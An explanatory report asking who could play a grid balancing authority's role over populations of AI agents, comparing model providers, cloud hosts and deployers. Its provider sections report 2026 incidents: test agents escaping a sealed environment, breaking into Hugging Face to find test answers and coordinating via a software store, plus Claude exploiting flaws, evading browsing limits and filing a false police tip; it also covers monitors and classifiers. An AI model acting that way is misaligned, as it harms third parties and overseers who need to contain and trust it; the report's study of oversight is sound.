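# Who could act as a balancing authority for populations of deployed AI agents?

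## How do grid operators contain a device fleet, and what is the question for AI agents?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by taking actions, such as sending orders or editing files, with limited human supervision. People and firms use agents to book travel, write software, answer customers and trade. An agent population is all the agents active at one time in some domain, whoever runs them and whatever model they use. Usually these agents are doing unrelated things, so their actions average out. The exception is correlated behavior, in which many agents do the same thing at about the same time because they share a model, a signal or a rule.

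Suppose fog closes an airport on a Friday evening. Ten thousand stranded passengers have each told an agent to get them home, and most of those agents run on one of three or four models. The agents read the same cancellation notice within seconds, rank the options in much the same way and all try to book the same early train. The train sells out, the booking site slows under the load, and the agents that missed out all switch to the same second choice. The trouble comes from so many agents acting at once, even though each agent is working properly and each passenger's request is reasonable.

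Grid operators face a version of this problem with device fleets, which are large numbers of small electrical devices, such as car chargers or home batteries, that follow a common tariff, signal or piece of software. If a cheap night rate begins at midnight, many chargers can switch on at once. Operators can usually contain the result because particular bodies are responsible for watching the whole system in real time, pay for standby capacity, and have legal authority to order generation or load to stop. In North American grid rules, the body that keeps supply and demand matched in one area is the balancing authority. Nobody has the same set of powers over AI agents, so the question is who could take on that role, and how much of it.

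### What the control room measures

An electricity network stores almost no energy itself, so generation has to match consumption from one second to the next. If consumption runs ahead, the heavy rotors in power stations slow slightly and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its target, which is 60 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Britain. If generation runs ahead, frequency rises. Every point on a connected grid has practically the same frequency, so one meter shows the net imbalance of the entire system even when nobody knows which devices caused it. (An agent population has no such single reading, which makes the job harder from the start.)

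Frequency does not show whose imbalance it is, though. The large North American grids each contain many balancing authorities, joined by power lines called tie lines, and a shortage in one area lowers the frequency for all of them. Each authority therefore calculates its area control error (ACE), a figure in megawatts for how far its own area has strayed from what it had promised its neighbors. The formula appears in NERC's *BAL-001-2* (2013), a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the nonprofit body that writes the continent's grid rules:

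Reporting ACE = (NIA − NIS) − 10B(FA − FS) − IME

NERC's *BAL-001-1*, an earlier edition, and NERC's *Project 2022-01 Reporting ACE Definition and Associated Terms* (2023) explain the symbols:

- NIA is net actual interchange, the sum of the power now flowing over all the area's tie lines. Exports count as positive and imports as negative.
- NIS is net scheduled interchange, the sum of the flows the area had arranged in advance.
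- B is the frequency bias setting, which reflects how many megawatts the area contributes automatically when frequency moves by 0.1 Hz. It is a negative number, because output goes up when frequency goes down. The factor 10 converts it from tenths of a hertz to whole hertz.
- FA and FS are the actual and the scheduled frequency.
- IME is a correction for known meter error.

As an example with invented numbers, an area might have scheduled imports of 500 MW and a B of −50. Consumption jumps, imports rise to 800 MW and the frequency falls to 59.98 Hz. The interchange term is −800 − (−500) = −300, and the frequency term is −10 × (−50) × (−0.02) = −10. ACE is therefore −310 MW, so the control room knows it has to make up a shortfall of about 310 MW.

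If the same jump happens in a neighbor's area, frequency still falls by 0.02 Hz, and this area's generators automatically produce an extra 10 MW. The interchange term is +10 and the frequency term is −10, so ACE is zero. This frequency bias term keeps the area's control system from treating the extra output as an error and cutting it.

The Western grid adds another term that gradually reduces accumulated clock error. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2024) approved revised definitions that let other regions do something similar.

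NERC also makes real-time visibility (knowing what the whole system is doing soon enough to act on it) a legal duty with set time limits. *BAL-005-1* requires a balancing authority's system to gather ACE data at least every six seconds. *Standard BAL-001-2* prohibits the one-minute average of ACE from staying beyond its limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes, and requires authorities to keep the readings, at the rate they took them, for the current year and the previous three. *TOP-001-6* requires each balancing authority to monitor its area, maintain redundant data links in its control center, and test those links at least every 90 days. Transmission operators, the companies that run the high-voltage lines, must assess the state of their network at least every half hour.

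### From automatic response to ordered cuts

After a sudden loss, the fastest remedies act first. The *Frequency Risk and Control Report* (2025) from the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the electricity system in Great Britain, gives British figures for this sequence.

When a grid loses power, inertia limits how fast frequency can fall before anyone makes a decision, because the spinning rotors of power stations release energy as they slow. The rate of fall is roughly ΔP × f / 2E, where ΔP is the lost power, f the normal frequency and E the energy stored in all the rotating machines on the grid. NESO plans for a largest loss of 1,800 MW and wants frequency to fall by no more than 0.5 Hz per second. That requires 1.8 × 50 / (2 × 0.5) = 90 gigavolt-ampere seconds (GVA·s) of stored energy. The failed generator's own stored energy, about 12 GVA·s, is also lost, so NESO proposed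 a minimum of 102 GVA·s.

If frequency fell by half a hertz per second, it would pass the lower statutory limit of 49.5 Hz after one second, which is too fast for a person to act. The response is therefore automatic. Batteries and other plant under contract measure the frequency locally and change their output without waiting for an instruction. As of February 2025, NESO secured about 2,000 MW of this automatic response at a time, out of some 5,000 MW that took part in its auctions.

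Fast response stops the fall in frequency, but batteries run down, so reserves have to take over. Reserves are capacity held ready to replace lost power or absorb excess power. In North America, automatic generation control adjusts the output of power stations, and sometimes demand, until ACE is back within bounds.

If reserves run short, operators turn to curtailment, which means ordering activity to be slowed or stopped. They can tell a power station to change its output or a local distribution company to disconnect customers. If frequency keeps falling too fast for operators to give instructions, relays in substations automatically disconnect blocks of customers at preset frequencies, starting at 48.8 Hz in Britain.

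NESO estimated that under its proposed policy frequency would fall to 49.2 Hz once in 23 years and to 48.8 Hz once in 30, at a cost of about £173 million a year. It holds enough response to cover the loss of any one registered generating unit or similar source. It chooses not to cover every case in which several fail at the same moment, because the market could not supply the volume and the cost would not be justified. In its previous report, NESO had estimated that frequency would fall to 49.2 Hz once in 29 years. The estimate worsened mainly because NESO reviewed its treatment of simultaneous events and found them more likely than its model had assumed. So even a well-run grid protects itself against one large failure and relies on other failures being independent of it. This matters for agents because correlated behavior undermines that independence.

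### Who may give the order

In North America, a control room's order takes the legal form of an Operating Instruction. When a balancing authority issues one, TOP-001-6 requires the transmission operators, generator operators and distribution providers that receive it to comply. They are excused only if they physically cannot carry it out or if doing so would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements, so they cannot refuse because of the expense. A recipient that cannot comply must inform the authority, and every recipient must be able to produce evidence of what it did, such as logs or voice recordings.

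The balancing authority must likewise obey its transmission operators. All of them must obey the reliability coordinator, which has the widest view of a region and the highest authority to order action to keep the system stable. NERC put that duty in a companion standard, with the same exceptions.

An operator that refuses an instruction can be fined up to $1,584,648 per violation per day under the relevant part of the Federal Power Act, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*, part of the continuously updated official text of US federal regulations. The fine makes clear in advance that operators must obey, but it is probably not their main reason for doing so, since a company that ignores an instruction in an emergency risks blacking out its own customers.

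The body that gives the orders follows standards drafted by a separate organization, NERC. In the United States, these standards bind only after the federal regulator, FERC, approves them, as it did the ACE standard in *Real Power Balancing Control Performance Reliability Standard* (2015). NERC and its regional bodies then audit compliance. This division of labor developed over decades and after several blackouts.

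Britain divides the same functions among fewer bodies. NESO does for the whole country roughly what balancing authorities and reliability coordinators do in North America. An industry panel looks after the technical rulebook, NESO's *National Electricity Transmission System Security and Quality of Supply Standard* (2026). The regulator, Ofgem, approves changes to the rulebook and enforces NESO's license. NESO can demand the information it reasonably needs from other companies in the sector. A government minister can direct NESO where national security is at risk, and NESO must follow the direction even if it conflicts with the rest of its license.

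Supervision of this kind can slow an operator down. NESO needed Ofgem's approval for its 2025 policy, which included a cut in the minimum level of inertia. The cut would reduce the safety margin but save about £96 million a year. Some respondents to Ofgem's consultation questioned NESO's methods and asked for more openness about recent incidents. Ofgem had an independent consultant's findings but still could not reach a conclusion, so it asked NESO for more evidence by the end of March 2026 and approved the policy only in May (Ofgem, *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, 2025).

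The duty to obey an Operating Instruction does not cover device fleets. TOP-001-6 places it on four kinds of organization, which include neither households with chargers nor the firms whose apps control the chargers. Large data centers have been in a similar position. PJM (2026), which operates the grid across a large part of the eastern United States, told its members of a NERC proposal to register large computing loads as a new kind of entity, so that reliability standards would bind them. The gap is tolerable for small devices because the distribution company can always cut the power to a street without the cooperation of the charger, its owner or its software.

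### Three hundred thousand chargers

Suppose 300,000 cars are plugged in overnight, each on a 7 kW home charger, and a cheap tariff starts for all of them at midnight. If every charger starts in the same second, demand rises by 300,000 × 7 kW = 2,100 MW. A sudden rise in demand affects the grid's balance in the same way as a sudden loss of generation. NESO's rulebook sets a normal loss at 1,320 MW and an infrequent one at 1,800 MW, so the rise would exceed the largest single loss NESO plans for. It would also match or exceed all the fast response NESO usually holds. With inertia at the proposed minimum, frequency would begin to fall by slightly more than 0.5 Hz per second.

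If each charger instead waits a random time between zero and 600 seconds, an average of 500 start each second, and the load rises by 2,100 / 600 = 3.5 MW per second. Random variation in that number is typically about 22 chargers, or 0.16 MW, which is too small for a control room to notice. The load still reaches the full 2,100 MW after ten minutes, but power stations and batteries have those ten minutes, rather than about a second, to follow a rise that operators can forecast and watch.

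British law already requires a random delay in chargers sold for private use at home or at work. Under *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), a charger must normally wait a random time of up to 600 seconds, chosen anew each time to the nearest second. It must also be able to wait up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be adjustable remotely over a network. With a maximum delay of 1,800 seconds, the ramp in the example drops to about 1.2 MW per second.

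*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* define weekday peak hours as 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm, and new chargers come with default charging hours outside them. This is sensible for the evening peak, but it could also lead a whole fleet to start charging at 10 pm. The delay in the same law partly solves this problem.

The rule takes little authority to run. The manufacturer builds the delay in, so nobody has to see the fleet, hold anything in reserve or send an order. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), a consumer-product regulator, enforces the rule, and OPSS's *Electric vehicle smart charge points regulations* (2024) sets out the regulator's powers.

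Rules for devices do not cover a company that controls a hundred thousand of them from a server, so the British government plans to license such companies. The draft regulations in *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES)*, from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, would make it an offence to carry out certain kinds of load control without a license. Ofgem would grant the licenses, and firms would have 12 months after applications open before the requirement takes effect. The regime would cover firms that control the flow of electricity into or out of home appliances and private electric cars in response to digital signals, according to the law firm CMS's *Smart Secure Electricity System (SSES) Programme*. License conditions would include financial and operational resilience.

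DESNZ's *Large load controllers tier 1 cyber assessment framework and associated guidance* acknowledges that nobody had previously regulated load controllers for cyber security and resilience. The gap matters because one compromised server could send the same command to an entire fleet.

The license does not exist yet. Parliament still had to pass the secondary legislation when Ofgem published its implementation decision, *Smart Secure Electricity Systems* (2026), on 7 August 2026. On the same day, DESNZ opened a consultation, *SSES proposed class exemptions* (2026), on which classes of firm to exempt. Once the license is in force, Ofgem would know who controls the fleets and could hold them to its conditions. That would be useful, but slower than a control room, which can order a cut within the minute.

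### Where the grid's own arrangement falls short

Grid operators can measure the power that passes through a substation, but often not the individual devices behind it. Rooftop solar panels and home batteries may show up only as a dip in a district's demand, which mild weather could also cause. The rules for these devices are still being updated. According to the Federal Register (2026), NERC asked FERC to approve a definition of "distributed energy resource" (a small generator or battery on a local network) and revised standards for the data that operators collect. Operators can manage without a full view because frequency shows whether total supply matches total demand, but a problem that lies elsewhere can catch them unprepared.

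That happened on 28 April 2025, when mainland Spain and Portugal lost power entirely. Spain had a national system operator, Red Eléctrica, with legal authority to instruct generators. *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula*, an account of the official investigation in the trade publication Digital Substation, puts the collapse at about a minute and a half and the lost load at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. Restoring supply took 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

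A panel of 49 experts investigated the blackout, led by two chairs from system operators that it had not affected. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission system operators, published the panel's final report in March 2026. The panel found no single cause and described an interaction of oscillations, gaps in voltage control, differences in how operators and plants regulated voltage, rapid reductions in output and generator disconnections in Spain. It called the system's inability to control overvoltage "key", according to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026).

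Unlike frequency, voltage is local, so it can climb to dangerous levels in one region while the frequency looks normal. Generators have relays that disconnect them when voltage gets too high, to protect the equipment. In Spain, voltage rose, generators disconnected, voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. Each relay may have worked as intended, but the relays' shared rule produced correlated behavior that ran much too fast for anyone to stop by telephone. Cutting load, the usual last resort, might not have helped either, because it tends to push voltage up.

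The legal powers still had value, but they help only where someone is measuring the right quantity and where automatic equipment, with suitable settings, covers the first seconds. According to Science Media Centre España's *Final blackout report by European operators*, the panel recommended better oversight and coordination, which still require an operator. Digital Substation also lists poor visibility of distributed generation among the root causes, so operators' limited view of small devices contributed to this failure too.

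An operator can also see a problem and have no means left to fix it. Watt-Logic's *Is Ofgem failing in its statutory duties* (2026), a critical blog, relays a report in the Times about an internal NESO document. According to the document, flows on the British network exceeded five limits on 23 June 2026, the worst by 700 MW, with "no available pre or post-action mitigation options". The account is third-hand and deserves some caution. If it is right, the operator had visibility and legal authority that day but lacked reserves.

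### Five questions for each candidate

Several kinds of actor might take on part of this role for AI agents. Model providers, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, train a model and serve it to users. Compute hosts are the cloud companies and data centers whose machines run models or agents. Platforms are the services on which agents act, such as websites, exchanges, payment networks and app stores. The public bodies are financial market regulators, AI safety institutes and regulators, and governments. Governments might issue an emergency shutdown order, which is a legally binding instruction to slow, suspend or stop an AI system.

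All of them would have to deal with deployers, the people and organizations that run agents for their own purposes. Some deployers use open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can run because their parameters are published.

The grid suggests what to ask of each candidate:

1. Can it see? A company that watches its own customers closely may still know nothing of the other agents in the same market. The view also has to arrive in time, and the Iberian case suggests that this could mean seconds.
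2. Does it hold reserves? Agents do work that somebody depends on. If they slow down or stop, people or other systems have to be ready to take the work over, and if they surge, something has to absorb the load.
3. May it order? A contract lets a company cut off its own users. Ordering a competitor's agents to slow down takes legal authority of another kind.
4. Will it be obeyed? Penalties help, and so does a switch upstream that works without the recipient's consent. An open-weight model on a deployer's own hardware may have no such switch.
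5. To whom does it answer? A body that can halt other people's agents can also do so by mistake, or to its own advantage. NESO needs Ofgem's approval for its frequency policy, and anyone who took on the role for agents would need some equivalent.

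## Can model providers see and slow the agents that run on their models?

Model providers are better placed than the other candidates to monitor and slow agents. An agent that uses one of Anthropic's, Google's or OpenAI's models must send a request to the provider's servers at almost every step to determine what to do next, so the provider can read what the agent intends to do and can refuse the request. But a provider can do this only for agents on its own models, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were slow to notice what agents they ran themselves had done.

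### What passes through the servers

A language model only produces text. To turn it into an agent, someone runs it inside a program, often called a harness or scaffold, that calls the model in a loop. The program sends the model the user's instructions, a record of the work so far and a list of available tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. The model replies with a message or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "search for trains after 18:00". The program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the updated record back to the model. Booking a journey might take twenty rounds.

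On each round, the provider's servers receive the instructions, the latest tool results and the identity of the account, and they generate the next tool call. The provider can also observe the action itself if it hosts the tool, for example by watching a page load in a browser it runs. When the tool runs on a customer's machine, the provider sees only the tool call and, one round later, what the customer's program sends back.

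Much of the debate about how to use this position goes back to Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*. By visibility they mean information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. (They call the companies that run agents for users "deployers". Here those companies are mostly model providers.) They examined three measures:

- Agent identifiers tell other parties that they are dealing with an agent, and perhaps which one.
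- Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, so that software or a person can step in. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on a certain tool, because the monitor has to decide at once.
- Activity logs keep a record for later. They help with harms that nobody would recognize at the time, and they let investigators trace an action to a user.

Chan and colleagues did not recommend adopting these measures immediately, because the same records could expose users to surveillance. But they did anticipate the problem of correlated behavior, noting that one agent that moves money or data quickly may be harmless, while vast numbers doing the same could crash a server or a market. They suggested that a monitor could combine information from many agents and flag when their collective activity passes a threshold.

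This would not be hard. In the example of the stranded passengers, 3,000 of the 10,000 agents might run on one provider's models. On an ordinary evening, that provider's agents might send the train company's site 40 searches a minute, and chance would move that count by about six either way (roughly the square root of 40). A jump to 3,000 would be unmistakable, and the provider could spot it within a minute if it sorted tool calls by destination.

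### What providers look for now

Providers' own accounts from 2026 are mostly about other dangers, namely customers who misuse models and models that overstep their instructions.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to an earlier edition of its transparency page (Anthropic, 2026). These totals show that the company can suspend accounts in bulk, but they cover every kind of breach, including use from unsupported regions, and many of the accounts may never have run an agent.

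A much smaller set of accounts gives a better idea of the serious cases. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned over a year for malicious cyber activity. About two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*.

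Misuse can continue for weeks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole AI access keys from their victims and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Misuse of a stolen key is hard to spot because the attacker's agents look like a paying customer's. In another intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the charging current of car chargers in customers' homes, so a single emergency may one day involve both a hijacked agent and a fleet of devices.

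Some of the newer checks are much faster because they act before the tool runs. In a technical report on an incident in July 2026, OpenAI describes an "auto-review" mode for its coding agent, Codex. A second model reviews any tool call that needs elevated permissions, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier the company has built for its own test environments. When a model tries to break out or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

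These checks resemble the automatic relays on a power grid, but they apply to one agent at a time. If 3,000 passengers' agents each booked a seat on a train, all of them would pass every check.

### The levers

A provider that decides to act can choose from several measures:

- It can lower a rate limit, which caps the requests an account may make in a given time. Such limits usually apply account by account, which is no help with the trains. If each agent makes 20 requests over two minutes, none comes near a limit of, say, 50 a minute, yet the 3,000 agents together make 30,000 a minute. A temporary cap of 10,000 a minute across all of them would stretch the rush from two minutes to six.
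- It can suspend an account, which stops every agent that uses it. This suits a fraudster better than 3,000 blameless passengers.
- It can disable a tool or capability and leave the rest of the model working. That is simple for a browser that the provider hosts. For a customer's own tool, the provider would have to filter the model's tool calls, and it would probably miss some.
- It can return to an earlier version of the model, which changes how agents behave without stopping them.
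- It can withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026. Every agent that depends on the model then stops, including the great majority that were causing no trouble.

OpenAI rolled back a model update in April 2025, though the case involved a chatbot more than agents. On 25 April it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model seemed slightly off. Users noticed within days and complained in public. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the old version on the 28th, which took about a day.

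One company changed the behavior of a product with hundreds of millions of users and reversed the change within about four days. No grid operator has that kind of control over every appliance in the country. But the company had introduced the flaw through the same update channel, and four days would have been far too long if the flaw had been a shared tendency to sell a falling stock. A rollback also misses some customers, because businesses that build on a provider's models can often stay on a fixed version.

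### Nine days in July

The July 2026 incident tested how well a provider could see agents that it was running itself. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of several models in an environment that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence:

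- 27 June: A monitoring tool flagged unusual scanning of the internal network. Staff traced it to agents in the test, which were using a software store as a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- 4 and 5 July: The agents' heavy traffic knocked out the software store. OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but resumed testing on the 7th.
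- 11 to 13 July: Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced the intrusion. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data.
- 19 and 20 July: A fresh alert led OpenAI to investigate. It found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, contacted the company again, and realized that the two of them were probably looking into the same incident. It stopped the tests.
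- 25 July: OpenAI halted all training and use of the research model behind most of the activity. It found and shut down one more version from the same family on the 29th.

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's own AI-assisted monitoring with the detection. Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct events from a log of more than 17,000 actions, but it still could not tell whose model was responsible. OpenAI (2026), in its first public statement, wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. That fairly describes the alert on 19 July, but the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement and eight days after the breach began.

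OpenAI points out that the agents ran without the safeguards it applies to customers. When it later ran auto-review on records of the incident, the system flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that it tested. This is a reasonable defense of its commercial service. But OpenAI was the provider, the deployer and in effect the host, so it had no customer privacy or contract to constrain it. It received an alert two weeks before the breach, but the people who reviewed it misjudged it.

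Since then, OpenAI has extended its monitoring of the models' written reasoning and set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something concerning. If staff cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It was still building tools to halt every test of a given type at once. Pausing within an hour of the first signal would be much faster than nine days, but still far slower than a grid control room.

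### Eighty-one days for a false tip

Anthropic's incidents show how much a provider can learn from its logs and how late it can learn it. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company blamed a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left the test environment connected to the internet.

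Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, it came across transcripts that the search had missed, including a fourth incident from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had its own model, Claude, review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. No other candidate for the balancing role is likely to have an archive like this, yet Anthropic still took about seven months to find the January incident.

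In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported a milder set of cases. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a fee or access token to reach data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considered the real-world impact minimal.

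The best-known case began on 18 July, when Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, Claude submitted a tip suggesting that it might have information. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to an officer. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's call to 7 October, 81 days after the tip was submitted.

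In this case the provider, Anthropic, noticed the problem, though the recipient did not. But an ordinary spam filter on the receiving end prevented any harm, and it was not specific to AI agents and worked without Anthropic's help. Anthropic notified those affected and adjusted Claude's training, which may help with future agents.

### Outside the provider's reach

Both companies were looking for misconduct by models they ran themselves. A balancing authority would have to deal with everyone's agents, most of which do nothing wrong, and providers lack several things they would need to do that.

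Each model provider can see only the traffic to its own models, as Mishcon de Reya notes, and sophisticated attackers may move to a competitor or an open-weight model for that reason. An agent may also switch between several companies' models, so no provider sees the whole task.

Providers also cannot see most effects in the world. The provider in the train example knows that its agents are trying to book seats. It does not know how many other agents are doing the same, how close the site is to failing, or how many passengers have given up and found a hotel. It can measure its own agents' activity, as a grid operator measures flows from its own area, but it has no equivalent of grid frequency to show the overall balance.

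A provider may have agreed not to keep records even of how its own models are used. In 2024, Chan and colleagues found that some companies already offered business customers terms under which they logged no inputs or outputs, and that some customers could also switch off safety filters. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. Under such terms a provider can still monitor requests live, checking each one without storing it, but it can't do the kind of search through past records that found Anthropic's January incident. When a customer reaches a model through another company's cloud, that company may hold the traffic and manage the customer relationship, and the provider may have to go through it for both.

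Once a company has published a model's parameters, it cannot throttle the copies, roll them back or find out who is running them. In July, Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which kept all data about the attack in-house. The next attacker could use an open-weight model with the same privacy. The episode also shows that the controls providers do have can hinder the victim of an attack during an emergency.

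A provider's authority over agents comes from its contracts with customers, which let it protect its own service and enforce its own rules. The contracts don't oblige the provider to keep a train company's website running, and only its customers have to obey it.

Providers also have a commercial reason not to slow their agents. If the provider with 3,000 of the stranded passengers slows its agents to spare the booking site, the other 7,000 agents take the seats. The provider's customers get home later than everyone else's, and some of them will choose a different agent next time. A provider might also use the power in its own favor, for instance by slowing a customer that has become a competitor and calling it a safety measure. Chan's *Visibility into AI Agents*, a short summary of the 2024 paper, raises the related worry that if services accept only agents from approved companies, users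 may be locked into agents that do not serve them well.

### Would a few large providers be enough?

Perhaps none of this matters much if a handful of companies supply nearly all the models. Chan and colleagues thought companies serving agents to users probably accounted for a substantial fraction of agent activity, because the most capable models were available only through them. That is still true of the most capable models, but Hugging Face's experience suggests that open-weight models are now good enough for a lot of serious work.

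If three providers each serve 30% of the stranded passengers and all three slow their agents, only 1,000 of the 10,000 still rush the booking site, and it may well cope. The providers would have to agree on when to act and by how much, and each would have to trust the others not to cheat. Overall market share is a poor guide to whether they could manage this, because shares vary by domain. A single popular travel app could put most of the passengers on one company's model.

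Concentration among a few providers might make agents easier to slow, because only a few companies need to act, but it also makes agents more likely to rush to the same option. The chance that two agents picked at random share a provider is the sum of the squared market shares. With three providers at 30% each, it is at least 3 × 0.3² = 27%, compared with 10% for ten equal providers. Agents from the same provider are more likely to use the same model, and so to rank options such as trains in the same way.

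### What deployers can see and stop

A company that deploys agents can keep much fuller records of them than any model provider can. It can log whether each tool call succeeded, what the call changed and which employee approved it. Its logs can cover agents that run on several providers' models and on open-weight models.

A deployer can also stop its agents without asking anyone. OpenAI was acting as a deployer when it responded on 20 July. Its staff shut down computing environments that the agents had created, deleted 22 administrator accounts, disabled 311 repositories that had served as message boards, and cut off outbound network access. These steps would have worked as well on agents that used another company's model.

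Large firms with security teams can see and slow the agents they deploy. This is harder when agents start other agents to help them. Chan and colleagues knew of no method for determining when this has happened, and a deployer that stops the first agent may leave the others running. A firm may also hesitate to stop agents it depends on while its competitors keep theirs going.

Most of the stranded passengers are also deployers, each running one agent on a phone. Any of them could tell their agent to wait ten minutes before booking, but they can't know that 9,999 other agents are trying to book the same train. If they did know, they would probably tell their agents to hurry.

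## Can cloud and compute hosts see or stop agents?

Many agents run on machines that belong to a compute host, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud. A host can switch off any machine it owns, whichever model is running there, so it can stop some agents that no model provider can reach. But it usually can't tell which of its machines are running agents or what those agents are doing.

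### Two programs, often on two hosts

An agent's model and the program that calls it need different kinds of machine. A large model needs AI accelerators, specialized chips that do many calculations in parallel. The calling program spends most of its time waiting for replies, so it can run on an ordinary rented server or even a phone.

An agent's program and its model may run on different hosts. Suppose some of the stranded passengers use a travel app that runs its agent program on AWS and calls a model in Google's data centers. Infrastructure staff at AWS would see ordinary servers exchanging encrypted messages with Google and the booking site, and those at Google would see busy chips. Neither group could follow a booking from start to finish.

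Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, examined what hosts know about the work on their machines, partly by interviewing six of them. Hosts already record who the customer is, how the customer pays, and what hardware the customer rents and for how long. They measure power use and network traffic to keep the equipment healthy, and some also measure how hard each chip is working. They do not normally collect the customer's code or data. For agents, this means roughly the following:

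| What the customer runs | What the host can normally observe | What it normally cannot |
|---|---|---|
| A model on rented accelerators | The customer, the number of chips, how busy they are, the volume of traffic | Which model it is, the prompts and replies, the users' purposes |
| An agent program on rented servers | The customer, the number of servers, where traffic goes and how much | Whether the program is an agent, its tasks, the effects of its actions |

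A host can infer some things from these measurements. For instance, training a large model keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy with little outside traffic. Heim and colleagues cite a test in which software distinguished ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, but they warn that real workloads are messier and that even a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. Such methods identify the kind of computing, which is of limited use here because an agent booking a train puts much the same load on a chip as a chatbot explaining the timetable.

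Counting agents this way does not work well either, because the count depends on the size of the model, which the host may not know. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. Suppose a customer's chips are doing 2 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. If the model has 100 billion parameters, the chips are processing 2 × 10¹⁷ / (2 × 10¹¹) = 1 million tokens a second, enough for 20,000 agents that use 50 tokens a second each. If the model has only 10 billion parameters, the same chips could be running 200,000 such agents.

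Network traffic is more promising. A host could count connections by destination, much as a provider could count tool calls, and so notice a rush on the booking site. It still wouldn't know whether the rush came from agents or from people using a travel app.

### Why hosts do not look inside

Hosts promise not to open customers' data unless maintenance or the law requires it. Without that promise, a bank or a rival retailer would be unlikely to rent machines from Amazon.

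Encryption increasingly backs up the promise. Customers can encrypt stored data and network traffic, and newer chips offer "confidential computing", which uses a protected area of the chip to hide code and data from the host even during processing. The same technology might eventually let a customer prove one fact to the host, such as which safety test it ran on a model, without revealing anything else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues noted that these techniques were not yet fully proven in commercial use.

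Privacy law also limits hosts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what companies may do with personal data. Heim and colleagues thought this limit was manageable because they were considering a few large companies building the most advanced models, and the GDPR mainly protects individuals. The limit is harder to manage with agents because a passenger's agent, for example, handles the passenger's name, card number and travel plans.

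When a host sells access to a ready-made model, though, the prompts go to a service the host runs, which puts it in much the same position as a model provider. Heim and colleagues left such services out of their proposal, although they thought some of the same measures could help there.

### Hosts as deputies of the regulator

Heim and colleagues want hosts to stand between governments and AI companies, much as banks apply money-laundering rules to their customers. They describe four roles:

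- As securers, hosts protect models and data from theft and sabotage.
- As record keepers, they retain information on who used how much computing, which helps investigators after an incident.
- As verifiers, they check who their customers are and whether the work matches what the customers declared.
- As enforcers, they limit or cut off computing for customers who break the rules.

One of their examples of enforcement is disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. However, they say hosts can easily cut off an account but cannot cut off a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Somebody else would have to tell the host which accounts the worm was using.

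The proposal suits the training of large models better than it suits agents. Training requires many chips in close communication. Heim and colleagues estimate that to keep a next-generation training run under a reporting threshold, a developer would have to split it among more than ten hosts, which would be slow and hard to hide. Agents that work separately run just as well when split up, so an operator could spread ten thousand of them across ten hosts, and each host would have only a thousand.

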